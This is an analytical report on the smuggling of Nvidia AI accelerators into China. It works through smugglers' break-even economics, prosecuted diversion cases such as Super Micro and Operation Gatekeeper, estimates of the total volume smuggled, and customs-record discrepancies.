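IFP estimates that the rule could allow sales of up to a million H200s. If Nvidia made them all from scratch, they would displace about 750,000 B200s, or 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is more than half of what Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

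Nvidia rejects the argument. In September 2025 it denied that making the H20 had reduced its supply of other chips, and in December it said that licensed H200 sales to China would not affect its ability to supply American customers. Nvidia has a good case for chips already in stock. Even IFP finds only weak public evidence that selling existing H200s to China would deprive American buyers, although some might want them at the Chinese price.

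Nvidia's position is harder to accept for new production. In March 2026, while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, the company reportedly moved manufacturing capacity from H200s to Rubin chips, which suggests that the two compete for capacity. But the figure of 1.7 is a maximum, because it assumes that memory makers cannot produce any extra stacks and that memory is the limit on B200 production. Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* (2026) converts chip volumes into the memory, packaging and wafers they use, so analysts can test such claims by comparing those amounts with world supply.

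Smuggled chips displace legal purchases more directly. If a B200 goes to Shenzhen while Nvidia has a backlog, another customer waits longer for one.

### A smuggler's sum

Suppose a smuggler buys goods for V and can resell them for m times V. Freight, middlemen and bribes cost c. There is a chance p that the authorities seize the shipment, in which case the smuggler loses the goods and pays a fine F. Diversion pays, on average, while

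(1 − p)mV > V + c + pF

The left side is the expected income and the right side the expected cost. Solving for p gives the highest risk at which the smuggler still breaks even:

p = (mV − V − c) ÷ (mV + F)

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists two reported deals with both a purchase price and a resale price. In one, a broker resold $180 million of hardware for $230 million, so m is about 1.28. In the other, hardware worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, so m is about 2. In the table, c is assumed to be 5 per cent of V, and the larger fine is twice V. With no fine, the first deal gives (230 − 180 − 9) ÷ 230, or 18 per cent.

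| Deal | m | Break-even risk, no fine | Break-even risk, fine of twice V |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 million resold at $230 million | 1.28 | 18% | 7% |
| $50 million resold at $103 million | 2.06 | 49% | 25% |
| Second deal, if the hardware cost $75 million | 1.37 | 24% | 10% |

The table includes the last row because the second smuggler's $50 million cost looks doubtful. The deal involved about 2,000 chips, and $50 million is exactly what 2,000 H100s would cost at Epoch AI's average of $25,000 each. The figure may be an estimate for bare chips, but buyers of this many usually want complete servers. At the first deal's hardware cost of $37,500 per chip, the second smuggler would have paid $75 million, which would make the two deals much more alike. Their resale prices are already close, at about $48,000 and $51,500 per chip, and a third reported order, of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, works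 out at $50,000 per chip.

If the authorities caught one shipment in twenty, well below the break-even risk of 18 per cent, the first smuggler would make an average profit of $29.5 million on an outlay of $189 million, or about 16 per cent. Delivery takes weeks, so the same money could earn that return several times a year. But the first deal is sensitive to costs. If c were 15 per cent of V instead of 5, its break-even risk without a fine would drop from 18 to 10 per cent.

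The formula treats smuggling as the work of one person who puts up all the money. In practice, several people share the work, and a broker who takes a commission on goods the buyer has already paid for may risk no capital. The formula also leaves out the risk of prison, which could worry an employee of an American server builder far more than a fine.

Licensed sales also reduce the demand for some smuggled chips. A Chinese company that can lawfully buy an H200 for about $27,000 has little reason to pay a smuggler's price for an H100. It has more reason to turn to smugglers for Blackwell chips, which are too powerful to qualify for case-by-case review under the January rule.

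### Why fines rarely reach people abroad

In cases of this size, American law limits civil fines to twice the value of the transaction. The maximum fine cuts the break-even risk by at least half, but only if the smuggler expects to pay it. BIS can collect from a company with offices or bank accounts in the United States, but a broker in Malaysia or a buyer in Shenzhen may have neither.

China's long record of smuggling American technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties, largely because the people involved were outside American jurisdiction, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Reselling controlled chips is not a crime in China, as Epoch AI points out, so the Chinese police have no reason to help enforce American export controls.

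Shell companies make fines even harder to collect. A smuggler can set one up online in days for a few thousand dollars, but an investigator may need years to work out what it has been doing, and by then it may own nothing. The "no fine" column is therefore more realistic for most buyers and brokers abroad. They mainly risk losing the shipment, and that risk largely ends once the chips are in China. Together, the two deals in the table would have earned about $90 million, or $65 million on the more cautious estimate, which is still more than the $55 million BIS had for all its export enforcement in 2024.

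### The puzzle of the low premium

Smuggled chips should cost more if smuggling is risky, but estimates of their price differ. Grunewald and Fist concluded from press investigations that they cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States, and that in 2024 they arrived within weeks. Epoch AI says resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charged.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from comparing smuggled chips with different legal prices. During a shortage, a small American company that buys from a reseller already pays well above what a cloud company pays Nvidia. The premium on a smuggled chip is therefore small relative to the reseller's price but large relative to the cloud company's. A smuggler's profit depends on the price the smuggler paid.

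A low premium is informative all the same. Where many smugglers compete, they undercut one another until the price only just covers their costs and risks. The formula above then gives the premium. With no fine and other costs of 5 per cent,

m = 1.05 ÷ (1 − p)

If smugglers expect to lose 5 per cent of shipments, competition should bring the resale price down to about 1.11 times the purchase price. That ratio should be 1.40 if they expect to lose 25 per cent, and 2.10 if they expect to lose 50 per cent. A premium of around 10 per cent therefore implies that smugglers expect to lose about 5 per cent of shipments, or fewer if their other costs are higher. Even the broker who resold $180 million of hardware at 1.28 times its cost must have expected to lose less than 18 per cent of shipments to make the deal worthwhile.

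Weak demand could also keep the premium low. Chinese companies might not have wanted smuggled chips much, because they could buy H20s or rent computing power abroad. But weak demand would also mean few sales, and reporters found single orders for thousands of chips. Grunewald and Fist think it more likely than not that smugglers moved over 100,000 in 2024. These quantities fit easy supply much better. The price evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a handful of interviews and from advertised prices, and some of the cheapest offers may have been frauds.

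A rising premium could therefore be good news for BIS, because if sales fall at the same time, smuggling has become harder. If sales rise too, Chinese demand has probably grown, as it may have in April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20.

### When tighter enforcement raises smugglers' revenue

The smuggler's calculation follows the approach of the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treated offenders as people who compare expected gains with expected penalties. Becker concluded that a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining each of them more, because raising fines costs less than detecting crimes. This works badly against overseas smugglers, because doubling a fine that a shell company will never pay has no effect. A government therefore has to raise the chance of seizure or the smugglers' cost of doing business.

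Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman extended the analysis in *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006), which is mainly about drugs. Tighter enforcement raises smugglers' costs, which they pass on in higher prices. The effect on their revenue depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. If it is below 1, purchases fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises, so revenue goes up.

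Suppose better enforcement raises the share of shipments that smugglers lose from 10 to 25 per cent. By the formula for m, the resale price rises by a fifth, from 1.17 to 1.40 times the purchase price. With an elasticity of 0.5, about 9 per cent fewer chips reach China, but smugglers' revenue rises by about 10 per cent. They also buy about 10 per cent more chips from the legal trade to replace the ones they lose. With an elasticity of 2, deliveries fall by 31 per cent and revenue by 17 per cent.

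Nobody has a good estimate of how sensitive demand for accelerators is to price. For China's leading AI companies, it is probably not very sensitive. The founder of DeepSeek, one of the best known, said in 2024 that the problem was the bans on advanced chips and that money "has never been the problem for us." At the time of the CNAS paper, the best banned chip was two to three times as fast as the best Chinese one. A smaller company that only wants to run finished models has more alternatives and would stop buying sooner as prices rose. Over several years, demand should become more sensitive to price as Chinese chips improve and buyers find other sources of computing power.

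Enforcement can succeed even if smugglers' revenue rises, because BIS's aim is for fewer chips to reach China, and in both examples fewer do. Where smugglers compete, they spend most of the extra money replacing lost shipments. But those who escape seizure have more to spend on concealment and bribes, which makes later enforcement harder.

The comparison with drugs is also limited because farmers can plant more coca to replace what the police seize, while smugglers can't make accelerators and must get each one from the legal trade. If distributors vetted customers more strictly, fewer chips would reach smugglers and the resale price would rise. Smugglers who still had a supplier would then earn more per chip without taking on more risk. A salesperson at a server builder who was willing to ignore signs of diversion might gain the most.

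## How do controlled chips leave the legal trade?

Smugglers depend on the legal trade for their chips. In the large American cases, prosecutors describe companies that bought chips and lied about who would use them, rather than companies that stole them.

### From Nvidia to the data centre

When Nvidia sells accelerators to a server builder, it knows which company has them, and each chip carries a serial number. The builder typically puts eight into a machine with its own serial number, then ships it. If the customer is Microsoft or Meta, the machine normally goes into a data centre the customer runs and stays there for years. Only a few companies have handled the chip, and they all have a good idea where it is.

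Smaller orders often pass through more companies. A distributor buys servers in bulk and sells them to resellers, usually on credit. A reseller finds the final customer and may also install the servers. The customer may then keep the machines in someone else's building, because renting space with power and cooling is easier than building it.

| Company | What it knows at first hand | What it usually takes on trust |
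|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Which server builder or distributor bought the chip | Who will finally use it |
| Server builder | Which machine holds the chip, and where it shipped that machine | That the named user will keep it |
| Distributor | Which reseller bought the machine | The reseller's account of its customer |
| Reseller | Who paid, and where the carrier delivered | That the customer is buying for itself |
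| Data-centre operator | Whether the machine is in the building | Who stands behind the tenant |

Sellers of controlled goods often ask for a signed end-user statement, which names the company that will use the machines and where it will keep them. A seller can check that the company and address are real. It is much harder to tell whether the machines will still be there in six months, and a buyer who moves or resells them doesn't ordinarily tell the seller. Serial numbers help identify a chip that turns up in the wrong place, but they don't show where a missing one has gone.

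Invoices are also a poor guide to where chips go, because the buyer is often billed in one country and the goods shipped to another. In Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for about 18 per cent of revenue, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2 per cent. Many of these customers were simply paying for machines in several countries from one regional office. Freight companies and warehouse staff know where the boxes are, but they may know little about the contents beyond the label.

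*DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because the leak was probably at its "customer's customer's customer". That description fits chips that pass through a distributor and a reseller, but it fits the biggest American prosecution less well. In that case, the suspect buyer allegedly dealt directly with one of Nvidia's customers, and one of that customer's founders was among those accused of arranging the diversion.

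### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw had co-founded the California server maker Super Micro in 1993, sat on its board and ran its business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". The indictment identifies the company only as a US manufacturer, but Super Micro confirmed its connection with the three men the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

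Prosecutors describe the alleged route in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified in the indictment as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, which forwarded them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Neither Super Micro nor the defendants had a licence for any of this.

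In March the department put the value of Company-1's server purchases in 2024 and 2025 at about $2.5 billion, though news reports often treat the whole sum as diverted. The department's firmer claim was an allegation that at least $510 million of servers reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. The broker in the $180 million deal described earlier paid roughly $300,000 for each eight-chip server. At that price, $510 million would buy about 1,700 servers and $2.5 billion about 8,300, but the numbers would be lower for newer, more expensive models. An FBI official spoke at the time of "hundreds of servers", so the true count is uncertain from the public record.

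The alleged shipments in those few weeks of spring ran at around $170 million a week, while Company-1's purchases averaged about $24 million a week over the two years. Prosecutors say the scheme became more brazen. The timing suggests that the approaching AI Diffusion Rule may also have been a reason. Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025, and the rule would have tightened access to accelerators across most of Southeast Asia. The Trump administration dropped it only days before that date.

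Much of the alleged deception targeted Super Micro. The company had to approve each allocation of scarce servers, so the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly gave it false records showing Company-1 as the end user. When Super Micro's compliance staff wanted to see the machines, the defendants allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, or non-working replicas. The department published photographs of some of them, taken in a rented warehouse in connection with a company audit in August 2025.

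The US Commerce Department arranged to inspect Company-1's purchases in December 2025. Before the inspection, according to the indictment, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the same replicas at the warehouse, moved labels and serial-number stickers onto them and repacked them, while surveillance cameras recorded the work. Sun then made false statements to the Commerce officer, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports. The Justice Department called this an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether the officer was deceived. An inspector could detect a relabeled replica by trying to run a program on it.

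On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a fourth man, the Chinese executive Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses him of using his companies as a front for buyers that included Singapore-based Megaspeed. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which draws on Associated Press reporting, says the server maker put Megaspeed on hold after a compliance check around late February 2025. Liaw then allegedly tried to get around the hold by asking Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf. He allegedly wrote in a text that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

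The quoted messages also bear on motive. In April 2025, Liaw allegedly wrote to Shao, "Thank you so much for bringing big business!" In July he allegedly urged Shao to order 256 servers quickly, to get an early share of the market. Liaw's job was to find business for Super Micro, and prosecutors said when they first announced the charges that the scheme's aim was to drive sales. An employee in that position is useful to a smuggler because a server builder gets much of what it knows about a customer from its own sales staff.

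Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Chang and Shao are fugitives. Super Micro is not a defendant. It says the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it has cooperated with the investigation. It has cut ties with the three men charged in March.

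Sun's plea settles his own guilt and makes it hard to doubt that somebody diverted servers on a large scale. It leaves open how many went to China and what Liaw knew. No jury has heard the evidence on either point, and Liaw's lawyers haven't yet tested Sun's account in court.

### Buying inside the United States

Company-1 took delivery in Southeast Asia. Other schemes began with a purchase inside the United States, where the seller needs no export licence because nothing has left the country. CBS News has reported on Chinese-owned companies that buy chips this way. BIS's rule on buyers with a Chinese parent covers only exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it does not apply to a sale from one Texas address to another.

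A Chinese-owned company can often legally buy controlled chips in the United States and run them in a data centre there for as long as it likes, but it breaks the law if it sends them abroad without the required licence. The seller also breaks the law if it knows this is about to happen and goes ahead with the sale, and the export regulations count deliberately ignoring the signs as a form of knowledge. A seller who asks no questions therefore takes some legal risk, but prosecutors have to prove what the seller knew.

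The best-documented example is Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation run from Texas. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $25,000 each, that would be about 6,400 chips. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them.

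Hsu and his company received more than $50 million of the funding by wire transfer from China. The government seized chips and cash worth a similar amount across the whole operation, so most of the goods were probably already gone. Three months after Hsu's plea, BIS made the H200 eligible for case-by-case licensing, but exporters still have to apply for a license, which Hsu had not done.

Prosecutors have also charged two other men in the investigation. One of them, Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, allegedly relied on associates who got chips through straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for someone else. These buyers claimed to be acting for customers in America or in countries where exports needed no licence. Gong's workers then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with an invented brand's at several American warehouses, and the export papers described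 the chips as generic computer parts.

Benlin Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing technology company. He allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips on behalf of a Hong Kong logistics company and agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China. When American officials detained some of the goods, he allegedly discussed what story might get them released. Both men are presumed innocent.

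If the allegation about Yuan's inspectors is true, it illustrates how much more a buyer has at stake in each box than Super Micro's auditors or the Commerce Department did. Someone who pays tens of millions of dollars for chips in plain boxes with a false name on them, and has no legal way to complain, has every reason to look inside before the boxes leave.

In a smaller case in Florida, federal prosecutors charged four men in November 2025 with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The men allegedly bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that had never handled a property sale. Prosecutors said the group exported 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, and that agents stopped two later shipments, one of 10 Hewlett Packard Enterprise machines containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s. Nearly $3.9 million came from China to pay for the scheme.

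In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send China more than $300 million of servers. According to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million worth of computer* (2026), his company, Earthmade Computer, made the alleged sales in 2023 and 2024. If the charge is proved, one small company moved nearly twice as much by value as Hsu's network, and about two years passed before anyone was arrested for it.

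Taiwan has brought its own indictment over 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip too powerful for case-by-case licensing. Taiwan's pursuit of such cases matters to the United States because American agents can't make arrests there, and the servers in the Super Micro case allegedly passed through Taiwan on their way to Company-1.

### A buyer with no use for the chips

In most of these cases, the buyer is an intermediary between a respectable seller and a customer in China. It can lawfully receive accelerators because it is in the United States or a country with lighter rules. It orders the chips in its own name but has little or no use for them itself. Hao Global was such a company, Janford Realtor allegedly was, and Company-1 was too, according to the indictment.

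The money tends to come from the receiving end of the trade. Hsu's company and the men behind Janford received wire transfers from China, and Shao allegedly financed purchases for Megaspeed and its customers. This explains how a small company can place an order far beyond its own means. Checking only whether a customer can pay therefore doesn't help a seller detect smuggling, because the smuggler's own customers have plenty of money.

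A better test is whether the buyer could use the servers it has ordered. At full load, 8,300 eight-chip servers would need more than 65 megawatts for the chips alone. Running them would take a large data centre with a grid connection, a cooling system and an electricity bill, but Company-1 showed its visitors a warehouse.

Leaving chips idle is expensive. An eight-chip H200 server could have earned about $280,000 a year in rent in late 2025. But data centres were so short of room that year that some honest buyers had to store servers until they had somewhere to plug them in. A compliance officer could have accepted that explanation for a few months, but it would have been much harder to accept from a customer that kept ordering.

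The schemes required different lies depending on where the hardware was bought. Someone who buys abroad has to deceive the server builder about the end user, because the server builder is responsible for the export. Someone who buys inside the United States may not have to tell the seller much, but must then get the goods past American customs, which is why false descriptions of the contents feature so heavily in the Gatekeeper charges. Buying abroad suits very large orders and seems to work best with help from inside the server builder. Buying in the United States needs no insider, and Hsu's case and the charges against Lui suggest that it can also move hundreds of millions of dollars of hardware.

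Court records probably exaggerate how often Americans are involved. Nearly all the defendants American police have arrested were living or travelling in the United States, while the two fugitives in the Super Micro case are a citizen of Taiwan and a citizen of China. If a reseller in Malaysia buys from a local distributor and sells to Shenzhen, the deal may never reach an American court. The middleman with no data centre, who is the typical buyer in the cases prosecutors can bring, may therefore be less typical of the trade as a whole.

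### Who ends up with them

Prosecutors say relatively little about the final users, most of whom are in China and out of their reach. The alleged customers in the Super Micro case include some with ties to the Chinese military. Shao owns a company that develops components for missile and radar systems, according to the Justice Department's account in The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). An FBI official said that Lui had sold to the Chinese government. The Gatekeeper charges mention a Chinese AI company. These are one side's claims, and officials have a reason to stress military links because they make a case sound more serious.

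Some evidence comes from studying the buyers. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, has reported on purchases by Chinese universities. Universities and state institutes are easier to study than private companies because they publish many of their requests for bids and notices of who won. In April 2024 Reuters used such documents to identify ten Chinese institutions that had obtained restricted Nvidia chips inside servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Taiwan's Gigabyte. The sellers were little-known Chinese companies.

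A tender shows that a university wanted a particular chip and that a local dealer promised to supply it, but rarely how the dealer got it. Reuters could not establish whether the sellers had imported the servers before the rules tightened in late 2023, in which case the sales may have broken no American law. Early import is a less convincing explanation for chips that Nvidia never sold legally in China. A Chinese dealer could have held A100s since before the first controls of October 2022, but not a B200, which Nvidia announced in 2024.

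Universities buy in small quantities, often a few servers at a time, so their purchases matter more for the controls' military aim than for China's total computing capacity. Procurement records are likely to miss the largest customers, because China's private AI companies don't have to publish what they buy.

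## How many chips have been diverted, and how can anyone tell?

Every total for smuggled chips is an estimate. Researchers add up the known cases, then guess how many went undetected. In the most detailed attempt, published in April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved computing capacity equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

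### Adding up the known cases

Epoch AI made two estimates, one from each end of the trade. The first counts chips leaving legal channels, based on twelve alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, and leaves out attempts known to have failed. These cases involve about 157,000 chips, or about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Many of the chips were Blackwells, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100s.

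Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that capacity. The servers in the Super Micro case contribute 141,000 H100-equivalents, and 50,000 chips that Nvidia couldn't find in an audit of the Singapore company Megaspeed contribute another 111,000. The other ten cases total fewer than 30,000 chips.

These counts involve some judgement. For Hao Global, the Houston company, Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 H100s that the plea deal treats as having reached China, although the $160 million in that case would have bought several times as many.

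Getting from the list to a total takes two adjustments:

smuggled capacity = alleged capacity × share that is real ÷ detection rate

The first adjustment allows for false or exaggerated allegations. Epoch AI assumes that about 80 per cent of what prosecutors and reporters describe is accurate, with a range of 61 to 94 per cent. The detection rate is the share of diverted capacity that authorities or journalists ever discover. If they discover a quarter of it, the true total is four times the amount they know about.

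A detection rate of 25 per cent is consistent with the low resale premium, which suggested that smugglers expect to lose only about 5 per cent of their shipments, because detection often comes long after the chips have arrived. When investigators catch a regular smuggler, they can read two years of messages and invoices and learn about hundreds of deliveries that nobody stopped.

### Dividing by a guess

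If 80 per cent of the alleged capacity is real, the known total is 282,000 × 0.8, or about 226,000 H100-equivalents. The first column of figures below shows that total divided by several detection rates. The other two columns show the results after further deductions.

| Detection rate | All cases at 80% | With deductions for the two largest cases | The same, without Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
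| 10% | 2,260,000 | 1,520,000 | 1,080,000 |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 | 430,000 |
| 60% | 380,000 | 250,000 | 180,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 190,000 | 135,000 |

The answer changes eightfold from the top to the bottom of the first column, and no evidence about chips shows which row is right. Epoch AI based its middle value of about 25 per cent on other crimes, citing detection rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. Tax authorities can estimate what they miss by auditing some returns at random, but nobody has audited a random sample of accelerator buyers.

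The rate could be higher because it measures capacity, and a scheme that moves billions of dollars of servers involves more people and leaves more paperwork than one that moves a suitcase of cards. But deals that have no connection to the United States mostly escape its prosecutors, and there may be a great many of them.

Epoch AI gives two ranges for this number: 10 to 80 per cent with a median of 25 in the main text, and 10 to 60 per cent with a median of 24.5 in a footnote. The footnote probably describes the model that Epoch AI ran. Researchers often use a lognormal distribution for a quantity that could be several times too high or too low, and the median of that distribution is the square root of the product of the two limits. That gives 24.5 for the footnote's range and 28.3 for the main text's. The discrepancy hardly affects the middle of the estimate, but a reader who relies on the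 main text will think a very low total is more plausible than the model implies.

Epoch AI's median for this side of the calculation is about 530,000, well below the 900,000 in the table, mainly because Epoch discounts the two biggest cases separately before applying the general 80 per cent. It values the Super Micro servers that reached China at between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion because, according to the indictment, "most" of them were diverted. Its range for Megaspeed runs from none of the 50,000 chips to all of them. Taking the middle of both ranges cuts the alleged total from 282,000 to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, which gives 610,000 after applying the 80 per cent and a detection rate of 25 per cent. The remaining difference presumably comes from how Epoch weights the values within each range, for example if it considers a low Megaspeed figure more likely than a high one.

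The Megaspeed figure has since become more doubtful. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, but did not say how many it found there. If Nvidia is right, the last column applies, and the middle estimate falls to 430,000. Epoch AI wrote that the true total was "almost certain" to exceed 300,000. That claim was a little too strong even in April, because Epoch's interval for this half of the calculation started at 180,000.

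### Counting sellers in China

Epoch AI's second estimate starts with the dealers who sell smuggled chips inside China. They operate fairly openly to attract customers, so reporters can find them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and contacted 25. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. One dealer said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

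The calculation multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds something for buyers who arrange their own imports. For 2024, Epoch AI puts the number of dealers between 38 and 150, and typical sales between 204 and 12,000 chips. The square-root rule gives middle values of about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips, so

75 × 1,560 ≈ 118,000 chips

Epoch AI assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers. Dividing by 0.82 gives 144,000 for the year. The full model gives a somewhat higher figure, because a few very large dealers can raise the total by more than many small ones lower it.

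The range for sales per dealer is extremely wide because a dealer has an incentive to exaggerate to a reporter posing as a customer, or to offer chips it doesn't have. Several dealers may also advertise the same shipment, which would make the market look bigger than it is. There is less evidence on the number of dealers in 2025, so Epoch AI widened that range to between 20 and 200. It also allowed for much larger dealers during the months when the H20 was banned, because the Financial Times had found one, Gate of the Era, that reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in that time. The newspaper put the whole trade in those months at more than $1 billion.

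This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Blending the two estimates

Both versions are Monte Carlo simulations. The computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from its assumed range and calculates the total. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the spread of the results gives the interval.

Epoch AI combined the two methods by averaging their draws, giving more weight to the diversion side because court documents support more of it. The result is 660,000, which is closer to the other side's 700,000 than to the diversion side's 530,000 despite the weighting. This happens because very high values are possible, and one high draw is enough to pull up an average. For example, suppose each method gives 200,000, 500,000 or 1.4 million, all equally likely. Each has a median of 500,000, but if you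 take one draw from each method and average them, the median of the possible averages is 800,000.

Averaging also narrows the interval, since a low draw from one method often offsets a high draw from the other. That is reasonable if the two methods' errors are unrelated, but they may be related because both methods use some of the same cases and newspaper investigations. The true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million, and someone who trusts the court cases more than the dealers' stories could defend a middle figure of 500,000 or less.

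### Three estimates with shared roots

Two earlier estimates are similar in size. Grunewald and Fist's CNAS paper estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with an interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

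| Median estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2025 | H100-equivalents, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 | 103,000 | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's yearly figures don't quite add up to its total because they are medians of skewed distributions, which generally don't sum to the median of the total. Epoch AI converted CNAS's estimate to 103,000 H100-equivalents. CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips were A100s, each worth about a third of an H100. Zakaria counted each of the 140,000 chips as one H100-equivalent, reasoning that smugglers would prefer the best models, so ChinaTalk's 2024 figure is about a third higher than the one CNAS's assumptions imply. Epoch AI's 2025 figure is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because it assumes that around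 half the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells.

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they share sources. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024 and starts its 2025 simulation from that figure. Epoch AI took its 2024 count of dealers and its range for sales per dealer from CNAS. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both rely on the Financial Times for the months of the H20 ban and on the Super Micro indictment for the largest single case. If the dealers exaggerated to reporters in 2024, all three estimates are too high. Epoch AI's main addition to the earlier work is its list of diversion cases.

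A single case can substantially change an estimate of how many chips have been diverted. The Super Micro charges raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 by 30 per cent, from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000, although the actual number of diverted chips had not changed.

### What the customs records show

Customs data offer a check that doesn't depend on dealers or on a guessed detection rate. The exporting and importing countries usually each record a shipment, and statisticians compare the two records to look for errors and fraud. In September 2026, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* made this comparison for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

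Smuggling would explain why the records differ in this direction. An importer in China can declare servers truthfully, because China does not enforce American export controls. The exporter in Malaysia has reason to hide them, and has had more reason since 2025, when Malaysia began requiring permits for shipping American AI chips. In June 2026, Malaysian officials at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit that had been declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another seizure in October, of servers described in the paperwork as electric components. If either shipment had reached China, Chinese records could have listed servers while Malaysian records listed something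 else.

The two seizures together come to less than 1 per cent of the gap. They confirm that false declarations happen, but not that they add up to billions of dollars, and such a gap can have several innocent causes.

Indirect trade could account for much of the gap between countries' export and import records. Customs services normally attribute an import to the country where the goods were made, even if they arrived from somewhere else. Malaysia makes many servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that Super Micro's new capacity in Johor can produce up to 5,000 racks a month, and that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn also assembles racks there. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, which then sells it to Shanghai, Malaysia records an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) explains that United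 Nations trade data also treat Hong Kong as separate from mainland China, so a chip that goes through Hong Kong can appear as two exports.

The same rule complicates the smuggling explanation. Chinese import data should list a server built in Taiwan and forwarded from Malaysia as Taiwanese, unless the importer misstates where it was made. An analyst could test the innocent explanation by checking whether Malaysia's recorded server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong are large enough to fill the gap.

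Other causes of the gap are smaller. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, but that adds only a few per cent, too little to explain the difference between $0.6 billion and $3.8 billion. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January are counted in different years, though over two years this mostly cancels out. Some of the machines may also have been legal to sell to China, such as ordinary servers or, until April 2025, those containing H20s, but customs categories for computers are too broad to show this. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of "computer systems" to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025 alone, up from $402 million a year earlier. Smugglers could have found $3.2 billion of servers in a trade that large, but its growth also reflects a boom in Malaysian data centres.

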